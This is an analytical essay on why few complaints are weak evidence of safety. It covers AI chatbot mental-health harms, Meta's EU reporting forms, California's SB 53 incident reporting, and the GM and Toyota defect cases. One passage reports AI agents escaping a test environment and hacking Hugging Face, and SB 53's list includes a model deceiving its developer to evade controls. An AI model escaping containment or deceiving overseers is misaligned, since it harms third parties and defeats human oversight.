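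The estimate could be far off in either direction. Suppose 500 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users will flag about 1,450 people, nearly three times the true number. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty, comparing it to testing for a rare disease, but did not say whether it had corrected the 0.07% for false alarms. Its method would also miss people whose messages gave no sign of their symptoms.

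OpenAI could have made a similar estimate in the spring of 2025, but it was not yet looking for signs of distress. The lack of alarming results from its monitoring was therefore no more reassuring than the lack of complaints.

### Why the two numbers do not give a reporting rate

Dividing 560,000 people by WIRED's seven complaints gives one complaint for every 80,000 people. This ratio does not measure the share of harms that people reported.

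A person who shows signs of psychosis may have been ill before opening ChatGPT, and ChatGPT may have answered well. OpenAI estimated that its latest update had reduced unsatisfactory answers in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but it did not publish the rate before or after the update. So outsiders cannot work out how many of the 560,000 people received a bad answer, let alone how many were harmed by one.

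People in distress also seek out chatbots, so signs of distress would appear in ChatGPT's logs even if the product harmed nobody. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, of whom 13.1% had used generative AI for mental health advice. Mills Rodrigo also mentions anecdotal evidence of delusions in people with no earlier mental illness, so previous illness may not explain every case.

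WIRED's complaints came from the United States over about two and a half years, while OpenAI's estimate covers users worldwide in a single week. The annual total would still be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week, but about 29 million if different people did each week. The mental health complaints that Gizmodo printed also date from before GPT-5 became the default, while OpenAI took its sample afterwards.

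The comparison does show how little the complaint count can rule out. If ChatGPT had seriously harmed one in 1,000 of the people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 560 people in one week. That share is invented, and seven complaints to a regulator don't support it, but they are hardly any evidence against it.

Medical records are another way to count cases without relying on complaints. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, describes a study at one large medical centre where 61% of the cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. This matters for complaints because a person with no previous episode may be slower to recognise what is happening. But a hospital can count only the people who come to it and whose chatbot use someone there learns about.

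Records can also understate AI's benefits. BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* describes a Danish search of nearly 54,000 patients' records for mentions of AI use. It cites the finding that chatbots relieved loneliness in only 32 patients as evidence against AI's ability to reduce loneliness. But a psychiatrist has little reason to write down that a patient enjoyed talking to ChatGPT. Unless someone asked every patient about benefits, the absence of recorded benefits is no better evidence than the absence of recorded harms.

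### Has anyone argued from few complaints?

OpenAI did not mention complaint numbers in its October 2025 post. Altman had written on X that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". In a later exchange with Musk, he said that almost a billion people used ChatGPT and "some of them may be in very fragile mental states".

These arguments rest on a small share of users rather than a small number of complaints. A share takes the total number of users into account, but Altman gave no percentage in either quotation. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range estimates how many people might be vulnerable, so it also can't establish how many ChatGPT has harmed.

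The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) came closer to arguing from silence. In August 2025, it asked whether delusions linked to chatbots were a widespread problem or a public health concern. It answered "Not yet", explaining that health experts had not had time to collect definitive data on how often they occurred. That explanation supports "nobody knows" instead. The article also cited Anthropic's finding that only 3% of conversations with Claude were emotional or therapeutic, but that figure doesn't measure how often such conversations went wrong.

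When an agency uses complaints to decide where to investigate, a harm that people rarely report can receive little attention, even if no one claims that few complaints mean little harm. The FTC's spokesperson did not claim this.

### What zero reports would prove

Suppose that an assistant has handled N conversations and nobody has reported a harm. If people report every harm, and each conversation carries the same independent risk p, the chance of seeing no reports is (1 − p)^N. For small risks this is very close to e^(−Np). Statisticians usually look for the highest risk that would still leave a 5% chance of silence. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that risk is:

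**95% upper bound on the harm rate = 3 / N**

With 10 million conversations, the bound is 3 in 10 million. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one report, but the bound does not mean that three harms occurred.

Now suppose people report only a share q of harms. The developer then receives reports at a rate of p × q, so the silence limits that product instead of the harm rate itself:

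**95% upper bound on the harm rate = 3 / (N × q)**

The hypothetical assistant in the first section had a q of 0.002, since only two of its 1,000 harms led to a report. The bound rises 500-fold:

| Share of harms reported (q) | Upper bound after no reports in 10 million conversations | Harms at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 10 million | 3 |
| 6%, the median for drug reactions | 5 in 1 million | 50 |
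| 0.2% | 1.5 in 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Unknown | None | Unknown |

The last row usually applies to AI products. If q could be arbitrarily close to zero, a lack of complaints is compatible with any harm rate.

A large number of conversations can make up for a small q, the share of harms that get reported, but only if the developer knows q. If q is 0.002, a developer would need 1.5 billion conversations without a report to show that the harm rate is below one in a million. A service with 800 million weekly users could reach that number in two weeks. But the developer can't estimate q from an absence of reports, so it would need a second, independent count of harms, like those researchers have made for medicines.

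The value of q also depends on the harm. Many people complained to the FTC about subscriptions, presumably because they noticed the charge and wanted their money back. If half of all double-charged customers would complain, then a lack of complaints from 10 million customers would imply a double-charging rate of at most 6 in 10 million. The same lack of complaints about delusions would be almost no evidence that delusions are rare.

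A likelihood ratio shows how much silence should change someone's mind by comparing how probable silence is under two hypotheses. Suppose that over 10 million conversations, the assistant either harms nobody or harms one conversation in 100,000, for a total of about 100 harms. If it is harmless, silence is certain, leaving aside mistaken reports. If it is harmful and people report every harm, the chance of silence is e^(−100), which is practically zero, so silence would be overwhelming evidence that the assistant is harmless.

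If q is 0.002, the developer of the harmful assistant should expect only 0.2 reports and has an 82% chance of receiving none. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.82, or about 1.2, so someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now be 55% confident that the assistant is harmless. If q is zero, silence is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and that person should stay at 50%.

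### "Proven in use"

Engineers have formal rules for using a clean record as evidence. Functional safety engineering deals with systems whose malfunction can injure people, such as car brakes or a chemical plant's emergency shutdown. Its standards let a manufacturer argue that a component is "proven in use", meaning that its service record shows it has few dangerous design faults. The general international standard, IEC 61508, and its adaptation for road vehicles, ISO 26262, both set strict conditions for this argument.

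IEC 61508 requires the component to have a restricted and clearly specified function. Its service record must come from the same configuration, used under the same or very similar conditions as in the new application. The manufacturer may count time in service only if people effectively detected and reported failures during it.

The standard's guidance on software uses the 3/N arithmetic. To claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours with 95% confidence, a manufacturer needs about 300 million hours without a failure and an adequate way of detecting any failure that occurs. In effect, q must be close to 1 before anyone uses the simple formula.

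For the most safety-critical car components, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one incident per billion hours. It accepts a lower confidence level of 70%, which replaces the 3 in the formula with 1.2, so a component with no incidents needs about 1.2 billion hours of service. The standard counts a failure as an incident if someone reports it to the manufacturer, the component caused it, and it could have compromised safety. Hours without an incident are therefore weak evidence of safety if the manufacturer doesn't reliably receive and investigate reports.

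ChatGPT would not meet these conditions. People use it for almost anything, and OpenAI changes it often. The April 2025 update showed that experience with one version of GPT-4o was poor evidence about the next, even though both had the same name. Above all, users do not reliably detect or report the failures that matter most.

Billions of conversations are still useful evidence, and a developer can make better use of them by searching for failures than by waiting for complaints. Suppose reviewers read 300,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no serious failures. If they would have recognised every one, the upper bound on the rate of serious failures is 1 in 100,000. If the developer measures q by testing the reviewers with planted examples, and finds that they recognise only 80%, the bound rises to 1.25 in 100,000.

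Reviewers would still need to agree on what counts as a failure. In OpenAI's work on mental health, clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's answers were acceptable. A low rate of bad answers also doesn't necessarily mean a low rate of injuries.

OpenAI also runs structured evaluations because conversations about severe distress are rare in ordinary use. Its October 2025 tests used more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations. An automated grader found that 92% of the updated GPT-5's answers met the company's standards, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI warned that error rates on these examples do not represent ordinary traffic, so multiplying the 8% failure rate by the number of distressed users would not reliably estimate how many received a substandard answer.

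Later tests covered a wider range of conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an evaluation, developed with more than 80 mental health experts, that includes everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of answers during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. The article also cites outside researchers who found that newer models respond better to delusions and dependence. These tests can show that a model has improved even if the number of complaints stays the same.

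## How the design of reporting channels changes complaint numbers

A company can change how many complaints it receives without changing the rest of its product. People are more likely to finish a short form than a long one, so q, the share of harms that get reported, depends partly on the form's design. The European Commission, which enforces much of European Union law, has pursued this problem at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

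### Meta's reporting forms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give people an easy way to report illegal content and to challenge decisions such as the removal of a post. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta in April 2024, and in October 2025 it announced preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram had met neither requirement.

Reporting illegal content to Meta took between 11 and 20 clicks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Users had to explain in legal terms what was wrong with the content, and prompts urged them to consult a lawyer first. A Guardian report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre adds that the European Commission suspected the form, which was meant for material as serious as child sexual abuse, of using "dark patterns", or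 deceptive design, that could confuse people and put them off reporting.

Small losses at each step of a reporting form add up. As a made-up example, suppose that 5% of people give up at every click. A two-click form would keep 90% of those who start, an 11-click form 57%, and a 20-click form 36%. Cutting 20 clicks to two would multiply the number of reports by 2.5, even if the amount of illegal content stayed the same. Real losses are unlikely to be the same at every step. A request for a legal argument probably drives away more people than an extra click does, especially people who know they have seen something terrible but don't know which law it breaks.

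Meta denied breaking the law. It said it had changed its reporting options and appeals process since the DSA took effect and was confident that they complied (Antena 3, *Comisia Europeană acuză platformele Facebook și Instagram că au încălcat legislația UE*). By the end of November 2026, however, it had offered changes that the Commission made legally binding. Meta has four months to bring the reporting tool within two clicks, fill in details such as a signed-in user's name, replace the legal explanation with a choice of common categories, such as fraud or illegal goods, and remove the prompts about lawyers. The Commission will then close this part of the case, so its findings about the form remain preliminary (TechCentral.ie, *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*).

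It is harder to establish whether Meta made reporting difficult on purpose. PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* explains that under the DSA, a platform can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and does not act quickly. A report can give the platform that knowledge, so a platform has a legal reason to prefer fewer reports. But some people report posts merely because they disagree with them, so a platform also has a legitimate reason to ask users to explain their reports.

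The appeals process had a similar fault. Users whose posts Meta had removed could appeal, but they couldn't explain why or attach evidence. If few of those appeals succeeded, that would have been weak evidence that Meta's decisions were right. Under the new commitments, users can write an explanation and attach up to three files.

### How fewer complaints can improve a company's statistics

The cost of reading user reports had earlier given Facebook a reason to want fewer of them. According to Newslaundry (2021), an internal strategy note of 6 August 2019 suggested saving money by reviewing fewer user reports, appeals and posts detected by Facebook's own systems. The note was among the documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee.

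Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that in 2019 Facebook cut the time human reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made "other tweaks" that reduced the total number of complaints. This also made its automated systems look more successful in public statistics.

The same effect could occur in a figure that Meta still uses. On 3 December 2026, the Commission announced separate preliminary findings about scam advertisements, including that users lacked adequate tools to report them. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta rejected the findings and replied that it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

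On those figures, Meta removed about 146 million scam ads before anyone reported them and about 13 million afterwards. If a more difficult reporting form had halved the second number, Meta would have removed about 6 million fewer scam ads, but the share it removed before any report would have risen from 92% to 96%. Since a bad reporting tool would raise this percentage, it is a poor answer to a complaint about the tool. The percentage also leaves out every scam ad that nobody removed.

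Facebook employees had used a tougher measure. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of the views of hate speech that broke the platform's rules. Another team's estimate in March 2021 was 3 to 5%. Both estimates compare removals with all the hate speech that people saw, whether or not anyone complained about it. Neither counts the views Facebook prevented by showing suspect posts to fewer people when its systems' confidence was too low for deletion.

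Facebook (2021) argued that it should be judged by prevalence, the percentage of content views that are views of hate speech, and not by how much it removes. It reported that prevalence had fallen by almost half, to 5 views in every 10,000. This doesn't contradict the engineers, because hate speech can be a tiny part of what people see even if automated systems remove very little of it. Facebook was right that prevalence better measures how much hate speech users see, and changing the reporting form would not affect prevalence.

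### AI assistants and people who are not users

The same choices affect AI assistants, starting with who can report a problem. A thumbs button beside an answer is no use to someone who never sees the answer, like the mother in Utah who complained to the Federal Trade Commission about her son. The Human Line Project's web form could collect accounts from relatives and friends as well as users. A developer that accepts reports only from inside a user's account will hear little from relatives and friends, who may be the first to notice that something is wrong.

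The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to the most powerful AI models. A developer that releases a new one must publish a way for "a natural person" to communicate with the developer. The person doesn't have to be a customer. But the requirement doesn't cover answering or counting messages, and an email address might be enough to meet it.

Developers must also decide whether a report should include the conversation. A reviewer who can read it can check the complaint, which the Federal Trade Commission could not do with the mother's report. But someone who has told a chatbot about a suicide attempt may not report a bad answer if a stranger would read the conversation. Letting users choose which messages to send would probably bring in more reports, but reviewers would have a harder time seeing how a long conversation went wrong, since users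 might send only the last few lines.

### California's public reporting route

SB 53 also lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to a confidential portal for these reports. The form must ask for the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, which an outsider often won't know.

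Few members of the public will have anything to report, because the law recognises only four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

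A catastrophic risk is a risk that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that encourages one person's delusion would not ordinarily meet any of these definitions, even if that person came to serious harm.

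In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack alarmed many AI researchers, but California said it did not meet the reporting threshold in the state's AI safety law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A count of zero critical safety incidents for that month would have been correct under the law, but it would not have shown whether developers had their models under control.

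The office must review reports from developers, who have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The law allows the office to review reports from the public but doesn't require it to. This spares a small staff from having to investigate every message, but it also affects the official figures. The version of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack requires an annual summary, starting in 2027, of incidents that the office has reviewed, so the summary will leave out any public report the office doesn't review. If the first summary contains no incidents from the public, readers won't know whether people sent nothing, sent reports that didn't qualify, or sent reports that the office didn't review. Readers can't request the reports to find out, because they are exempt from public-records requests.

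California may soon require more kinds of AI incidents to be reported. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend mandatory reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including attacks like the one on Hugging Face (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations he released on 18 November include wider incident reporting (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). If legislators agree, the number of reported incidents should rise even if developers become more careful.

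### More reports and more noise

Making a form easier brings in reports of real harm that people would otherwise have kept to themselves. It also brings in more mistaken and trivial reports, and these may grow faster, because someone who is only mildly annoyed is more easily put off by a long form. In this invented example, 10,000 people see illegal content and 100,000 see legal content that they dislike:

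| | Difficult form | Easy form |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of illegal content | 100 | 500 |
| Reports of legal content | 50 | 2,000 |
| Total reports | 150 | 2,500 |
| Share that are correct | 67% | 20% |
| Correct reports found by staff who can read 500 | 100 | 100 |

The easy form collects five times as many correct reports. But if the staff can read only 500 reports and choose them at random, they find 100 correct ones, the same number as before, after doing more than three times as much work. A company that improves its form without hiring more reviewers or sorting the reports may gain nothing.

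Sorting complaints is the easier remedy. If users pick a category, reviewers can start with reports of child sexual abuse and leave complaints about rude comments until later. The categories Meta has agreed to offer should make sorting simpler than it was with free-text legal arguments. For AI incidents, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the sorting of incoming information among the early design choices that will shape for years how California manages risks.

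With more reports to review, reviewers will also make more mistakes, including removing some legal posts. This makes the improved appeals process more important.

For safety, an easy form with good sorting is usually better, because reviewers can discard mistaken reports but cannot recover those that people abandoned partway through. The argument is weaker for an agency that lacks both the staff to read reports and the power to act on them, since people who never get a reply may stop reporting.

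### Comparing counts after a change

Complaint counts are comparable only while the reporting channel stays the same, including the form, the categories, the rules about who may report, and the effort put into reading reports. When Meta introduces its new form, reports of illegal content in the EU should rise. Part of the rise will come from people who would have given up on the old form. Another part may come from reclassification, because Meta has also agreed to separate these reports from reports about breaches of its own rules. The rise will not mean that illegal content has surged, or that Facebook is more dangerous in Europe than in countries that still have the old form.

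Meta could measure the effect of the new reporting form by giving it to a random half of its European users for a month. Both halves would see much the same content, so a difference in the number of reports would come from the form. Reviewers could also check a sample of reports from each half to estimate how many of the extra reports were correct.

Outsiders can make a rougher estimate by comparing countries, if Meta publishes the numbers. Suppose monthly reports rise from 10,000 to 30,000 in the EU and from 10,000 to 12,000 in a country that kept the old form. If EU reports would have risen to 12,000 without the new form, the form multiplied them by 2.5, and an analyst could divide later EU figures by 2.5 to compare them with earlier ones. News coverage of the new form might also prompt Europeans to report more, which would make 2.5 too high.

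Even a good estimate of how much a new form increases reports would be an average across types of complaint. The old form's demand for a legal explanation may have stopped more victims of scams than people angry about hate speech. If the new form multiplied scam reports by five and hate speech reports by only 1.2, dividing both by an average of 2.5 would make scams appear to have doubled and hate speech to have fallen by about half, even if neither had changed.

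## The GM ignition switch: complaints that were filed and not understood

Sorting complaints into categories helps only if each complaint goes into the right category. From 2003, owners of small General Motors (GM) cars reported a deadly fault to the company and to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Some described the fault exactly, but GM did not recall the cars until February 2014.

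### One fault, two symptoms

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related models turned too easily. A knee against the key ring, a heavy bunch of keys or a bump in the road could move it from "run" to "accessory". The engine then stopped, and the driver lost power steering, power brakes and the airbags.

GM's first recall covered 619,122 cars, according to its consent order with NHTSA (2014). *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, reports that by June 2015 GM had recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States and its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries. A year earlier, Insurance Journal (2014) had reported at least 13 deaths. The fund's approvals were not court findings, but they suggest that early counts were far too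 low.

Most owners could see only part of the problem. A driver who coasted safely to the roadside after the engine stalled learned nothing about the airbags. A driver who crashed could see that the airbags had failed, but might not know that the key had moved. So the two groups' complaints seemed to concern different faults.

### How the reports were coded

In September 2003 the driver of a Saturn Ion told NHTSA that the engine had shut off three times when a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM. Her car had turned off three times while she was driving, and a service manager had reproduced the fault by knocking her keychain with his knee. She called it "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one."

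The Inspector General's auditors traced how such reports, and others from GM itself, were coded:

| What the report described | Who coded it | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Ion engine shuts off when a knee hits the keys (2003) | NHTSA contractors | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch |
| Cobalt stalls when a GM employee's knee hits the key holder (2005) | GM | Engine and engine cooling |
| Pontiac Solstice turns off when a GM employee's knee hits the key ring (2007) | GM | Electrical |
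| GM repair bulletin about keys turning by accident | GM | Steering |
| Fatal Cobalt crash in which police suspected the switch and the airbags | GM | None of the listed parts |

Some of this miscoding was probably innocent. Manufacturers had 24 codes for vehicles that can contain more than 15,000 parts, and NHTSA staff declined to advise them on which to use. But staff also told the auditors that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid reporting a fire. NHTSA had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records.

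Owners who complained to NHTSA had to choose the faulty part from a list of 18 that its website did not define. The employee who was the first to read the complaints estimated that 50 to 75% named the wrong part, and that about a quarter contained too little information to show whether there was a safety problem. An owner whose car dies on a motorway can hardly tell whether the engine, the wiring or the switch failed.

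Between January 2003 and the recall, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about faults of every kind in the recalled vehicles, and only three mentioned a death. The death and injury reports that GM had to submit by law included about 90 with at least one death. Not all of these involved the switch, but the contrast shows how poorly owner complaints captured fatal crashes. When NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems in 2011, the Cobalt ranked 15th for consumer complaints, fourth for fatal incidents and second for injuries.

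Warranty claims were another possible clue. The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014) notes that later investigations found a substantial number of airbag warranty claims for the Cobalt. But NHTSA received only quarterly totals of warranty claims and could not trace a claim to a particular car without asking the manufacturer for more information.

### GM treated stalling as an inconvenience

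GM knew about the stalls by February 2005, when it sent dealers a notice explaining that the switch turned too easily and could cause a stall. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) records that the notice told dealers to suggest that customers remove unessential items from their key chains. GM did not send the notice to owners.

Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, investigated the delay for GM. In his Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), he said that the engineers had not considered the stalls a safety issue. In 2004 and 2005 they did not understand that turning the key to the accessory position would disable the airbags. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* describes this as misclassifying a safety problem as "customer inconvenience". MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell'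 began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that GM's committees debated whether possible repairs were worth the cost, and that Valukas concluded the classification had directly reduced the urgency of finding a repair.

The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputes part of this account. It argues that Valukas omitted documents showing that GM's top management regarded stalling as a safety defect. If so, some people at GM, like the Cobalt owner who wrote in June 2005, understood the danger without needing to know about the airbags.

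GM's attempts to check the complaints were poor. A product safety team tried to reproduce the fault by driving in a company parking lot, according to Insurance Journal. Several owners also told NHTSA that their dealers could not reproduce or diagnose it. These failed tests were weak evidence against the complaints, because a test drive could easily miss the fault without the owner's keys, a bump from the driver's knee or a pothole.

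GM also obscured the best clue its investigators had in the crash data. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one but kept the same part number. Crash data then differed markedly between cars from before and after model year 2008, but the records suggested that every car had the same switch. An investigator who trusted the records would rule out the switch as the cause of the difference. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart and compared them. Valukas testified that GM still took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

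### One screener, 330 complaints a day

NHTSA received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, or about 330 every working day. The Inspector General's auditors found that one employee screened them all and decided within seconds whether each deserved a closer look. He spent roughly half the day on other work, so on an eight-hour day he had about 44 seconds per complaint. He forwarded about 10% to eight advanced screeners and set aside the rest.

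He worked without formal guidance. He forwarded most reports of airbags that had failed to deploy but gave engine problems a lower priority. He was therefore likely to forward complaints about the GM switch's most dangerous effect but not complaints about stalling, which pointed to the cause.

In 2013, NHTSA began requiring advanced screeners to record the reasons for their decisions. From then until the recall, it received 926 complaints about the affected vehicles. The initial screener forwarded 27 of them (3%) to the advanced screeners. Eleven of these alleged that front airbags had not deployed, but the advanced screeners took none of them further, noting "no actionable trend indicated" or "minimal hazard". Half of the advanced screeners told the auditors that they did not consistently search for similar complaints, which is how they would have found a trend. The three who covered airbags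 had no training in them.

NHTSA also missed some field reports because the statistical filter it used to select manufacturers' reports for review could not read the .docx files that GM began sending in 2012. Thirteen reports on Cobalt airbags from 2012 and 2013 may have involved the switch. Staff reviewed one before the recall, and noticed only after the recall that the filter had missed the other 12.

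NHTSA introduced this two-stage screening in October 2010, so the screening cannot explain the agency's earlier decisions not to investigate. Staff made those decisions after noticing a possible problem.

### The decisions of 2007 and 2010

In September 2007 an NHTSA screener proposed an investigation into airbags in the Cobalt and Ion, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. The head of the screening division saw a pattern of airbag failures that "does not exist in their peers", according to an email quoted by Claybrook (2014), a former head of NHTSA.

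A panel rejected the proposal that November without recording why. Staff later told the Inspector General's auditors that the panel had blamed the airbag failures on unbelted drivers and on cars leaving the road. An airbag investigator had also argued that the complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars, contradicting the head of screening. NHTSA lacked a good way to settle such disagreements. It did not consistently work out what results its statistical tests would give if there were no defect, even for manufacturers' data.

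The panel asked staff to keep monitoring the problem, and a senior official wanted the agency to "jump on" it. The screener responsible for monitoring it left in 2008, and his manager did not reassign the task.

In February 2010, new complaints led another screener to reconsider the proposal. The airbag investigator found that the complaint rate was falling, so the screener dropped the proposal. If the investigator's analysis included later cars with the stronger switch, the rate could have fallen while the older cars remained just as dangerous.

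That same month, two employees reviewed a report on a fatal Cobalt crash in which the key had been in the accessory position. Neither passed on the findings. One said screening was not his job. The other did not remember the report but said he would have noted only issues in his own area, which included engines.

NHTSA also preferred cases that were likely to end in a recall, partly to keep its credibility with manufacturers. About 70% of its investigations in 2011 and 2012 ended in one. An agency can achieve a high rate by not investigating uncertain cases, so this figure does not necessarily show that NHTSA was doing well.

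### Could NHTSA have found the cause?

NHTSA defended itself by saying that GM had withheld information it needed. In May 2014 the Department of Transportation said that NHTSA had reviewed airbag data in 2007 and 2010 but lacked the evidence to open a formal investigation. GM had not told NHTSA about the defect. NHTSA (2014) also found that a supplier had warned GM about the Cobalt's airbags as early as 2009.

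The volume of records also supports the defence. In its reply to the audit, NHTSA said that 28 screeners, analysts and investigators had received more than 1.6 million records over a decade, or nearly 58,000 each. A few complaints about knees and key rings are easier to pick out of that many records when a reader already knows that they matter.

The Inspector General's auditors examined the information NHTSA already had, not whether GM had been candid, and found the explanation for the airbag failures in the agency's files. In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper reported on a fatal crash involving a 2005 Cobalt. He had searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about the same model's ignition turning off while driving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain. He concluded that the key had probably turned to the accessory position and prevented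 the airbags from deploying.

GM sent NHTSA the trooper's report that June. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file, but neither noted his explanation. One of them, the airbag investigator, saw that the key had been in the accessory position but blamed the airbags' failure to deploy on the delay between the first and final impacts. A separate NHTSA crash investigation had identified the switch as a possible cause in April, but the defects office did not review that report.

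The cause was therefore discoverable in 2007, though probably not by counting complaints. Five complaints were too few to show how often the switch failed, but they were enough for the trooper to explain what he had found in the wreck. He started with one crash and looked for similar accounts, while NHTSA's screeners looked for a trend across thousands of complaints.

NHTSA conceded much of this in *NHTSA's Path Forward*, its own review of the case, published in June 2015. It admitted that it had missed clues and misunderstood the technology, but maintained that GM had hidden information, according to IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case* (2015). Automotive Fleet's *Safety Team to Help NHTSA Improve Defect Probes* (2015) adds that GM gave scant answers and invoked legal privilege, and that NHTSA did not push back. GM's secrecy made the investigation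 harder, but it does not explain why NHTSA's staff overlooked the trooper's report.

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations, including better guidance for people filing complaints and quality checks on how staff review them. Safety Research & Strategies' *Response to NHTSA's "Path Forward"* argues that investigators routinely rejected analysis from outside the agency and the car industry, a deeper problem that the agency's review still understated. In the GM case, a state trooper and a plaintiff's expert made the two crucial findings.

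### Sorting complaints about AI products

Users of AI products also report what they experience, and how those reports are sorted determines what can be learned from them. Suppose a fault makes an assistant lose the beginning of long conversations. One user complains that it ignored his instructions, and another that it recommended a medicine she had said she was allergic to. If support staff file the first complaint under "memory" and the second under "medical advice", neither category may look unusual, and the first complaint may seem too trivial to investigate.

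A developer that keeps only the totals cannot discover the connection. If it keeps the full complaints and lets reviewers search across categories, a reviewer investigating the allergy case could look for other complaints that the assistant had forgotten something. With permission to read the conversations, the reviewer could then check whether the assistant had lost the beginning of each one.

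## Toyota's unintended acceleration, and complaints that follow publicity

While NHTSA was overlooking complaints about GM's ignition switch, it was receiving complaints about Toyotas that accelerated by themselves. Many arrived after a fatal crash and a series of recalls had put the subject in the news. Some described real faults in the cars, but many others probably came from drivers who had pressed the wrong pedal, and nobody could tell from the number of complaints how many were of each kind.

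### Floor mats, pedals and a fatal crash

Between 2003 and 2006, four petitions from Toyota owners led NHTSA to look into unintended acceleration. The owners had searched the agency's public complaint database and found accounts like their own. Some suspected the electronic throttle control, which uses sensors and software instead of a cable to connect the accelerator pedal to the engine. Toyota had introduced this system in the Camry in model year 2002.

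NHTSA closed all four cases without a recall. In 2012 the National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* reviewed the agency's reasoning. In most of the incidents, the car had been moving slowly and the driver reported that the brakes failed just as it accelerated. Government investigators had concluded in the 1980s that the throttle and brakes could not plausibly fail together without leaving physical evidence. NHTSA therefore decided that the drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake.

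In 2007 NHTSA's analysts noticed five complaints that did not fit this explanation. These drivers had been travelling fast, and the accelerator had stayed down after they released it. Inspectors found that a loose rubber floor mat could trap the pedal. The agency then surveyed owners of one of the models, the Lexus ES 350. Of the roughly 600 who replied, 35 said a mat had interfered with the pedal. Toyota recalled the mats.

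In August 2009 a Lexus ES 350 on loan from a dealer crashed near San Diego, killing four people. A floor mat made for another model had trapped the accelerator, and the driver had braked repeatedly until the brakes overheated. Toyota issued a second recall to reshape the pedals. It issued another in January 2010 because a pedal part could stick, and Congress held hearings in February.

The National Academies reproduce an NHTSA chart in which complaints from October 2008 to December 2010 rise and fall around the crash, the recalls and the hearings. They attribute the increase to publicity from these events, which prompted more drivers to complain, particularly owners of recalled Toyotas.

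Even counting the complaints took work, because NHTSA's form had no category for unintended acceleration. In early 2010 staff searched ten years of complaints about all makes of car:

| Stage of the search | Complaints |
|---|---|
| All complaints, January 2000 to 5 March 2010 | 426,911 |
| Contained a relevant keyword | 19,269 |
| Reported unintended acceleration, after staff read them (model years 1998–2010) | 9,701 |
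| Gave enough detail to work out what had happened | 5,512 |

Of the 5,512 detailed complaints, 69% concerned cars that had been stationary or moving at under 15 miles per hour, as did 84% of those that involved a crash.

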